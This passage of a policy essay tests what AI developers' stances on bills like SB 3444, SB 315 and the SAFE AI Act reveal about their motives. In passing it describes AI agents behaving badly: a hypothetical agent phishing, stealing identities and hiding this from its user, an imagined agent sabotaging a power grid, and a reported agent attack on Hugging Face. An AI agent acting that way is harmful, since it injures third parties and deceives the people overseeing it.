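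Bankers say the regime has changed their behavior. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. The survey found less evidence of change among more junior staff, whom the regime holds less directly responsible. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of SMCR 2020* (2020), and the great majority reported better behavior. Both surveys asked people to assess themselves, and the organizations running them had reasons to want favorable results. Banks were also adjusting to other reforms. The BIS, an international organization of central banks, notes that regulators commonly combine individual accountability with pay rules and protection for whistleblowers, so it is hard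 to attribute improvements to any one measure.

Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, argued that the regime was sound in principle but falling short in practice. Regulators fined very few senior managers in its first seven years. A rarely used penalty can still influence people whose careers it would end, but bankers may worry less as years pass with few cases.

Some early effects of the Senior Managers Regime look like self-protection. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that fewer people wanted senior jobs and that those who held them were acting more defensively. Regulators may later accuse an executive of failing to take reasonable steps, so the executive has a reason to record every step, useful or not, much as a bank has a reason to report every odd transaction. Executives evidently care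 enough about blame to do extra work to avoid it.

The industry's later complaints were mostly about paperwork. In July 2025 the British government proposed to reduce the regime's administrative burden but still hold named people responsible. Banks may object only to the paperwork, but complaining about it is also a more respectable way to oppose a rule that makes executives answer for their decisions.

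## What each motive predicts about rules for frontier AI

Rating agencies let issuers print their ratings in official documents until Congress made the agencies liable for mistakes. Employers offered to do extra paperwork if the government protected them from lawsuits. Each group's reaction to a specific rule was better evidence of its motives than anything it said about regulation in general. AI developers' reactions to specific rules can also help identify their motives, provided that each motive leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

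The table below shows how four hypothetical developers, each with a single motive, would likely react to each rule. The developer in the last column wants rules that bind every developer. Each rule is considered separately and compared with having no federal rule. Licensing here means a company needs official permission to build powerful models, whereas pre-release approval applies to one model at a time. A numerical risk limit is an official ceiling on the chance of serious harm, such as 1 in 10,000 a year.

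| Rule | Blame displacement | Competitive advantage | Heading off a harsher law | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Mild opposition: it creates evidence and moves no decision | Mild support: the cost is fixed, but small | Strong support: it is the cheapest concession | Support: rivals can see what each other is doing |
| Third-party audit | Support if a pass counts as meeting an official standard | Support if smaller rivals must pay for audits too | Support if developers choose the auditors | Support if the auditors are independent |
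| Embedded evaluators | Opposition unless they approve releases: they see a lot and decide nothing | Support only if they cost rivals more | Opposition to a legal duty, though a voluntary scheme may help | Strong support: they can confirm that a rival has slowed down |
| Pre-release approval | Support if the retained blame share falls far enough | Support if it delays newcomers more | Opposition: this is the harsher law | Support if every frontier developer needs approval |
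| Licensing | Weak support: a license covers the company, not a particular release | Strong support: it keeps newcomers out | Opposition: officials could shut the company down | Support: losing a license is a serious penalty for racing |
| Numerical risk limits | Strong support: the company can cite an official number | Support if rivals would fail | Opposition unless the limit is loose | Support if outsiders can check the estimates |
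| Safe harbor | Strong support: it cuts the legal share toward 0 | Support if only large companies can qualify | Mild support, but the company would trade it for a milder law | Indifference: it does nothing to slow rivals |
| Strict liability | Strong opposition: the legal share stays at 1 | Opposition, unless compulsory insurance prices out startups | Opposition: damages could exceed any fine | Acceptance: it makes racing expensive for everyone |
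| Preemption | Strong support if it ends state lawsuits | Little interest: fifty sets of rules hurt startups most | Strong support: it removes harsher state laws | Support only if the federal rule is at least as strict |
| Limits on the pace of development | Mild support: the company can blame the law for delays | Support from the leader, opposition from companies behind | Opposition: they restrict the core business | Strong support: this is the rule it most wants |

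A real developer may have all four motives, and its lobbyists may ask only for what they think Congress will pass. One failed prediction therefore doesn't rule out a motive, but several should make us doubt that it is the main one.

### Rules that separate the motives

Liability does the most to separate a developer that wants to shed blame from one that wants common rules. In the earlier model of pre-release approval, a company gained from approval only if it kept less than five ninths of the total blame. Suppose half of that blame is legal liability and half is public blame. If approval leaves the company fully open to lawsuits, it already keeps half of the total. It would then gain from approval only if it kept less than a ninth of the public blame:

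(1 + public share) ÷ 2 < 5/9, so the public share must be below 1/9

Dictators in the Zurich experiment kept about 31% of their punishment after delegating, a share that would be far too large for approval to benefit the company. But if a safe harbor removed all legal liability, the company would do slightly better with approval (62 instead of 60) even if it kept all the public blame. A company trying to shed blame should therefore resist approval that leaves liability intact. An executive who only wanted relief from the personal burden of deciding might still accept it.

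Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, even if it was careful. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that a company has little reason to keep investing in safety once officials have approved its product, while liability gives it a reason for as long as people use the product. He adds that strict liability has "no compliance component." A company trying to shed blame would therefore dislike strict liability, since following a rule would not protect it.

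A developer that wants common rules has less to fear from strict liability. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 30 for racing made slowing down the better choice, and liability would have the same effect if racing added more than 30 to a company's expected damages. A developer with this motive should also be willing to bind itself before a law requires it, at least in ways that don't make it lose the race, such as admitting evaluators.

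A developer seeking an advantage would care most about who has to follow a rule. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early federal draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. In the earlier example of compliance costs, the mid-sized developer would have to pay, but the startup, with revenue of exactly $50 million, would not. A market leader with this motive would want to keep the threshold that low, so that the rule covered companies just as they became serious competitors. A developer that wanted common rules would object to any revenue threshold, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train a dangerous model without being covered.

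A developer's lobbying over the regulator's budget could also help reveal its motive. In comments on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a pre-release check would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models. A developer trying to shed blame needs a regulator that the public takes seriously, so it should want CAISI to have plenty of staff, as should a developer that wants officials to check its rivals. A developer that only wants to avoid a harsher law would be content with an impressive law and a weak office to enforce it.

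Numerical limits on the probability of harm are also a good test of motive, but proposed laws often contain other kinds of numbers. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is acceptable. A developer trying to shed blame would press for a limit on that chance, so that after a disaster it could say its own estimate had been below the official limit.

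### Positions that fit every motive

Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Support for regulation in general, or for federal testing in particular, is very weak evidence of motive. Testing could give a company results to cite after an accident, but it could also burden small competitors, satisfy Congress with little effort or show the company what its rivals are doing.

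Support for a rule doesn't help identify a developer's main motive if every motive makes that support equally likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives each of the four motives a 25% chance of being a developer's main one, and expects 90% of developers to support federal testing whichever motive they have. Learning that a developer supports testing leaves the probability of each motive at 25%.

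The observer expects 80% of developers that want common rules to accept strict liability, compared with 20% of those seeking an advantage and 10% of those with either of the other motives. If the developer accepts it, the chance that it mainly wants common rules rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 67%, and the chance that it mainly wants to shed blame falls to about 8%.

Support for a rule also proves little about a company's motive if the company would have to do what the rule requires anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. A developer that has already hired those auditors gives up almost nothing by endorsing an audit law.

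Bills that combine several rules make motives harder to identify. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models, but would also override state AI laws. A developer might support it only because it would override those laws. A draft that a House Democrat proposed in October would be a clearer test of motive, because it was meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

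### The three bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues identify three serious frontier AI bills before Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

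The FRONTIER Act changed the most on this point. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that preemption would start immediately while the private auditing market would take years to set up, and that the bill left developers to decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat.

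Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place. It relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. If a developer liked the July version but not the revised one, preemption was probably a large part of what it wanted.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The bill would also rely on independent organizations for testing. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. This complicates the test of motive, because a developer that already waits for informal approval would not be giving up the power to decide alone. It might support the bill just to get a predictable procedure.

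Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, or limit the resources used to develop them.

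When the sponsors published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, Rep. Sara Jacobs said the bill included civil penalties and called it "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

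The next table applies the earlier predictions to each bill.

| Bill | Blame displacement | Competitive advantage | Heading off a harsher law | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Little enthusiasm: it offers no binding standard to cite | Depends on which rivals must pay for verification | Support, with a request to restore preemption | Support, with a request for binding standards |
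| MONITOR Act | Support if approval brings legal protection, otherwise opposition | Strong support if newcomers struggle to win approval | Opposition | Support |
| SAFE AI Act | Support for official standards, strong opposition to the liability clause | Depends on coverage, with opposition to the liability clause | Strong opposition | Strong support, including for the limits on pace |

The SAFE AI Act is the clearest test because it would give outsiders more control without relieving developers of liability. Weil gives an example of a harm its liability clause might cover. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities, and hides this from the user. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution. Weil helped design a bill there that would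 make the developer liable if a human would be liable for the same conduct, as long as neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended that conduct or could have foreseen it.

If a government evaluator had tested that agent and found nothing wrong, the developer could tell the public that the government had missed the danger too, but under a rule like this it would still have to pay the victims. Its retained share of public blame might fall, but its share of legal liability would stay close to 1. A company trying to shed blame would gain little from the evaluation, and the evaluator's notes might help the victims in court.

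If a developer supported the whole bill, including the liability clause, that would be strong evidence that it wanted common rules. Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a developer that sincerely wanted common rules might think that 18 months was too long to wait, or doubt that the government could recruit enough good evaluators.

The changes developers request may be better evidence of their motives than whether they support the bill. A developer trying to shift blame would ask for a safe harbor for models that the evaluators had passed. One seeking a competitive advantage would try to extend the bill's costs to smaller companies, and one trying to prevent a harsher law would try to add preemption and remove the limits on pace. A developer that wanted common rules would ask for the bill to take effect sooner.

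### What developers have said so far

No frontier developer appears to have endorsed or opposed any of the three bills by name in the days after the new texts came out. The developers' earlier proposals are the best available guide to their positions.

Amodei's essay of November 30 proposed something close to the SAFE AI Act, combining embedded evaluators, pauses and a power to block models with continued liability for developers. Anthropic had also agreed to admit evaluators before any law required it. Both are consistent with a wish for common rules. But the Act's sponsors had published their outline 11 days before the essay, so Amodei may partly have been adjusting to what Congress was already considering.

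Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated confidentially until *Politico* published it on October 16, looks very different. It used the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the July FRONTIER Act but required the risk to be imminent. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and could never have set standards for evaluators or what counts as a safe model. The evaluators could certify themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

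Blame displacement explains this draft poorly. A company looking for someone else to blame would want official standards and a government decision to cite, and the draft offered neither for an ordinary release. An evaluator that certified itself and was paid by the company would offer little protection from blame after a disaster. The draft would have preempted some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and stopped states from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. These provisions would have restricted regulators more than people suing for damages.

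A wish for common rules doesn't explain Anthropic's draft much better. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits, which would do little to reassure one developer about another. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification, was more hopeful about such a market. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he praised the July FRONTIER Act but wanted verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. But Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. These provisions suggest that concern about safety influenced at least part of the draft.

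Cheap audits would also give a large company little advantage over small ones. Of the four motives, heading off a harsher law fits the draft best, because the draft set a high bar for blocking models, limited what states could do and left Congress as the only route to stronger rules. Hashim suggests a related explanation, that Anthropic was protecting itself after the government's export controls shut down two of its models. The draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model.

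Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated since June, which makes the draft harder to explain as a response to September's political pressure, although a company can anticipate a harsher law months ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had previously said it hoped states would keep passing stronger safety laws, which is hard to reconcile with the draft.

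The confidential draft is probably better evidence of what Anthropic wanted in October than the essay is, because the company was not seeking public credit for the draft. By the end of November, the company may have changed its mind, or just decided that a weak bill could no longer satisfy Congress.

OpenAI has proposed less about the rules that best distinguish the motives. Its early support for licensing, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions, would suit both a company seeking an advantage and one wanting common rules. Blame displacement could also explain why Altman and Brockman proposed shared thresholds in November 2026, because after an accident a company could point out that it had met an official threshold. Their position would be more informative about their motives if they also accepted liability for models that had met the thresholds.

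Google DeepMind's position fits blame displacement less well, because the industry-funded standards body that Hassabis preferred would give the company little protection from blame. The proposal would suit a company trying to avoid a harsher law, though Hassabis may also have thought that it could start work sooner than a government agency.

Support for limits on pace extends across companies. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed the July petition asking the government to help develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI impose limits, which would legally bind companies whose leaders have so far only asked the government to make such limits possible.

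## What developers have asked for on liability

If developers want to avoid blame, one would expect them to ask for protection from lawsuits. Two Illinois bills tested that prediction in the spring of 2026. Within about six weeks, OpenAI went from supporting a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes to disavowing the shield and endorsing a stricter bill. Anthropic opposed the shield from the start.

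### The shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February. The bill dealt with "critical harm," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone's use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

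The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for such harm if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a summary of its test results. The developer would have written the protocol itself, without needing official approval, and could have redacted trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety rules for powerful models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, regardless of the results.

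A developer that was only careless would therefore have kept its protection. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter under the law on highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, who helped design the Rhode Island liability bill, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible."

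Under this threshold, if a careless developer's model had helped someone make nerve gas that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the families could have sued under ordinary law. If the gas had killed 100, the developer would have owed them nothing as long as it had the right documents.

In the earlier cases of blame displacement, somebody else at least appeared to make or approve the decision. SB 3444 gave no regulator a say in whether to release a model. It would have moved the cost of a disaster to the victims without giving the public an official to blame, so it looks more like an attempt to escape liability than to displace blame.

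OpenAI gave a different reason for supporting it. According to PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that the country needed federal rules to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements." The bill's text somewhat supports this explanation, because the whole act, including the shield, would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A company that mainly wanted lasting protection would not have chosen that clause unless it expected Congress to do nothing or to offer better protection.

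### OpenAI disowns the shield

Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The company backed the Illinois bill SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire an outside auditor every year, and prohibited them from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." The bill's text provides only for fines, which the state attorney general would collect, although Munis reported that it would make developers liable for severe harm to children. Victims would have kept whatever rights to sue they already had.

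The ban on unreasonable risk does not fit the blame displacement motive well, because a developer would still have had to decide for itself whether a risk was reasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision afterward. A company that wanted someone else to make its hard decisions would want officials to decide in advance whether a risk was reasonable.

SB 3444 was in trouble within days of OpenAI's testimony. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, said 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. In mid-April, Cunningham wrote that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers.

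In May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate new written testimony, which Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published in part. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. Some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called the blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

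This explanation is hard to believe. In April, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) had described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI," a description that Transformer attributes to the bill's sponsor. The shield was also too central to the bill to overlook easily. SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything but offered the shield only to those that did, so without the shield, a developer would have lost nothing by ignoring the bill.

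At the same time, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which Anthropic told WIRED it had backed first. Transformer traces the bill to SB 3261, though its name matches that of another bill by the same senator, listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) page.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' lawsuits after a catastrophe | Barred if the developer met the conditions | Left to existing law | Left to existing law |
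| Outside audit | Optional | Every year | Every year from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine for a developer | None specified | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| OpenAI | Supported it, then disowned the shield | No reported endorsement | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

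The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. The House passed SB 315 unanimously the following week. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. SB 315 was the first American law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

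The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an auditor to check that they do. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds. The developer must publish the audit report with redactions. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

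Under SB 315, a state agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, but only the attorney general can seek larger fines. The maximum fine of $3 million equals about 24 minutes of Anthropic's sales at the revenue rate it had reached by August. A violation alone does not entitle a victim to sue, but under section 30 the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law." The published audits could even help victims, since an auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements.

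Legislators softened the bill before passing it. They moved its effective date from 2027 to 2028 and added the clause ruling out private suits over violations, according to the Daily Herald. Other amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and others about auditors' qualifications and trade secret protection. The final law does not include the ban Anthropic had supported in SB 3261 on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

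### A minimum or a complete defense

Under SB 315, a developer has to meet the law's requirements, but a court can still decide that it should have done more. SB 3444 treated compliance as a complete defense to anything short of recklessness. A lawsuit against Harrow, the imaginary developer from earlier, could end differently under the two bills.

One of Harrow's agents, working unsupervised, breaks into a power company's control system and destroys $1.2 billion of equipment. Harrow had published a safety protocol and followed every step, and its test results looked good. But the protocol left out a test that most competitors ran and that would have exposed the fault. The power company sues for negligence.

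If compliance is only a minimum, Harrow can show the court its protocol and a clean audit, but the power company can still argue that a reasonable developer would have run the missing test. If the jury agrees, Harrow pays the full $1.2 billion.

If compliance is a complete defense, the missing test hardly matters, and the power company has to prove that Harrow acted recklessly, for instance by showing that its managers knew about the fault and released the model anyway. Harrow did not know, so the power company or its insurer bears the loss.

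A legislature can also choose a middle option, such as presuming that a company that complied was careful unless the other side proves otherwise. The Labor Department proposed such a presumption for retirement plans but dropped it from the final rule. The next table uses invented probabilities that the power company would win. It also assumes that, before release, the chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000, and that the missing test would have cost $500,000 and eliminated the risk.

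| What compliance is worth | Chance that Harrow loses the suit | Expected damages once the attack has happened | What the test would save Harrow, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum | 60% | $720 million | $720,000 |
| A presumption of care | 30% | $360 million | $360,000 |
| A complete defense | 5% | $60 million | $60,000 |

The test is worth running for society as a whole, because it costs $500,000 and prevents an expected loss of $1.2 million. But if Harrow cared only about its own money, it would run the test only if compliance were a minimum requirement that did not end its liability. This is why Weil objects to cutting off liability. A developer might answer that nobody can foresee which missing test a jury will consider essential, and that one verdict of this size could bankrupt a careful company.

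Insurance could address developers' fear of ruin without leaving victims unpaid. PPC Land compares SB 3444 with the Price-Anderson Act, which created insurance pools funded by the nuclear industry. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Charlie Bullock, the critic of Anthropic's draft bill, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to estimate the size of the risks. A company that feared ruin but was willing to accept responsibility could have proposed something similar in Illinois, but SB 3444 contained no insurance requirement or compensation fund.

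### Earlier fights over liability

In 2024 the two companies had also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It required developers of models trained with more than $100 million of computing power to take precautions against catastrophes. The original version would have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a developer over poor precautions before anything had gone wrong.

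In a July 2024 letter to the state legislature, Anthropic asked for nearly the opposite of what a developer trying to displace blame would want. It proposed dropping the new agency and most enforcement before harm occurs, and instead penalizing developers whose models had caused a catastrophe. A developer that wanted to share the blame would have welcomed an agency whose guidance it could cite after a catastrophe.

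Anthropic's letter did ask for one kind of protection, which was for courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. In Harrow's case, a good plan would have counted in the company's favor without ending the suit. A company that does not expect to cause harm also has little to lose from penalties imposed after harm, and Anthropic may have cared mostly about avoiding rigid rules while safety methods were still changing.

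Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

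Two bills from 2025 offered developers legal protection for meeting standards. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected a developer from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have had to publish technical documents on how the model worked and where it was likely to fail. The protection did not cover recklessness. If a doctor relied on a wrong dosage from a model, the patient would have had to sue the doctor. This is blame displacement in the ordinary sense, because the blame would have moved to a person who had made a decision.

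California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state authorize private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defense in injury lawsuits. A company in Harrow's position could then have cited an outsider's judgment as well as its own paperwork, so SB 813 fits blame displacement better than SB 3444 does. But neither bill is strong evidence of what frontier developers wanted, because a senator promoted SB 813 and the best-known supporter of SB 3444 was Fathom, the group that promotes independent verification.

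### Asking Washington to override the states

Developers have been more open about wanting federal law to displace state law. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Google also asked for preemption. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* essay, calling it too blunt, and the Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

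OpenAI then sought a similar result from California. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay by nomadsvagabonds, called the request an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage." The requested safe harbor would have protected OpenAI from a second set of rules at the state level, but not from claims by people its models had injured.

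Most of the preemption campaign targeted state laws written for AI. The ten-year ban made an exception for general laws that treated AI like anything else. The White House proposal of March 2026 said states should not be allowed to "regulate AI development." In May, Representative Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. A medical device company can use preemption to defeat an injured patient's lawsuit, but a federal law that overrode only state AI statutes might still allow ordinary negligence suits. Requests for preemption are therefore better evidence that developers wanted one set of rules, or milder ones, than that they wanted to avoid paying for harm.

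OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent a total of $50 million lobbying the federal government between January and September 2025, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. That sum covers every subject they lobbied on, not just liability.

When Congress failed to act, OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane told Bordelon (2026), in *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that the company wanted large states to copy one another's laws and "de facto create a national standard," an approach he called "reverse federalism." *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as examples. A company that wanted matching state laws had a reason to support whichever Illinois bill could pass, and by May that was SB 315. This does not explain why OpenAI's first choice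 included a liability shield that neither California nor New York had adopted.

### The lawsuits already under way

By the time SB 3444 failed, developers were already facing lawsuits. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a dozen against OpenAI, with claims including wrongful death and mental distress. One family says ChatGPT advised a school shooter on how to use a gun and when to attack. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports another suit over a teenager's fatal overdose and one by the state of Florida.

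In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Two months earlier, Altman had told Tucker Carlson in an interview to hold him accountable for the model's moral choices. Companies routinely deny liability when sued, so the answer is weak evidence of why OpenAI wants regulation. But it does show that an executive's acceptance of responsibility in an interview may do little to help a plaintiff.

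In what may be the most serious case, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. More than a dozen state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would so have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, which is difficult while standards of reasonable care are still forming. Laws like SB 315 could help settle those standards. A developer that broke its own published framework would have trouble claiming that it had been careful, while one that followed it would have a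 stronger defense but could still be held liable.

SB 3444 would have done almost nothing about these suits. The injury cases involve far fewer than 100 victims, and an Illinois shield would not have stopped California from suing. If OpenAI had mainly wanted relief from the claims it already faced, it would have asked for a different law. The shield would have helped only with a future disaster, and a company that believed its own warnings would expect its largest losses to come from one.

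### What explains the split and the reversal

OpenAI and Anthropic build similar models and could face similar claims after a catastrophe. If a wish to escape liability drove frontier developers in general, both should have welcomed SB 3444. Anthropic's opposition is only weak evidence against such a general motive, because the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic had little to lose by opposing it, and doing so made the company look better than its main rival.

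Anthropic's consistency on liability is more persuasive. It asked for penalties after harm in 2024, rejected the shield in April 2026, and in November Amodei wrote that following AI laws should not protect companies from liability. Over the same period, it went from resisting enforcement before harm to asking that the government have the power to block models before release. A company using regulators to escape blame would have asked for more legal protection as it offered to give up more control.

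OpenAI's reversal looks mostly like a response to criticism. The bill's sponsor had already said it would probably not survive when Niedermeyer disowned the liability shield, so OpenAI gave up very little. Transformer wrote that the company might have gained a "newfound appreciation for the stakes," or that Lehane might have been "simply reading the room." It would be easier to believe that OpenAI had sincerely changed its mind if it had admitted holding the earlier view.

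OpenAI could have dropped the liability shield without supporting SB 315, so its support for the bill needs a separate explanation. OpenAI went further than much of the industry. The American Innovators Network, a trade group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. A group tied to Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman support, endorsed the bill only after it passed. In a July article for the Daily Herald, OpenAI singled out the audits for praise.

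That support also cost developers little. Latham & Watkins told developers in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the law would require no significant new spending for more than a year if they already complied with the California and New York laws. Developers may also have a competitive motive. In August OpenAI publicly supported California's transparency law, SB 53, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that this could help the company keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

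OpenAI's new position on liability is less of a commitment than Amodei's. Niedermeyer said only that the company did not support one particular safe harbor, so it could still support another.

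## Who developers want to have the final say on releases and uses

Whoever has the final say on an AI system's release or use could have prevented a disaster it causes, even if someone else is liable for the damage. Between June and November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published plans to give up some of that authority. In June, the US government also took some of it without a new law, by intervening in one Anthropic release and one OpenAI release. The two companies' reactions help show whether they wanted what they said they wanted.

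### An agency, a forum and a standards body

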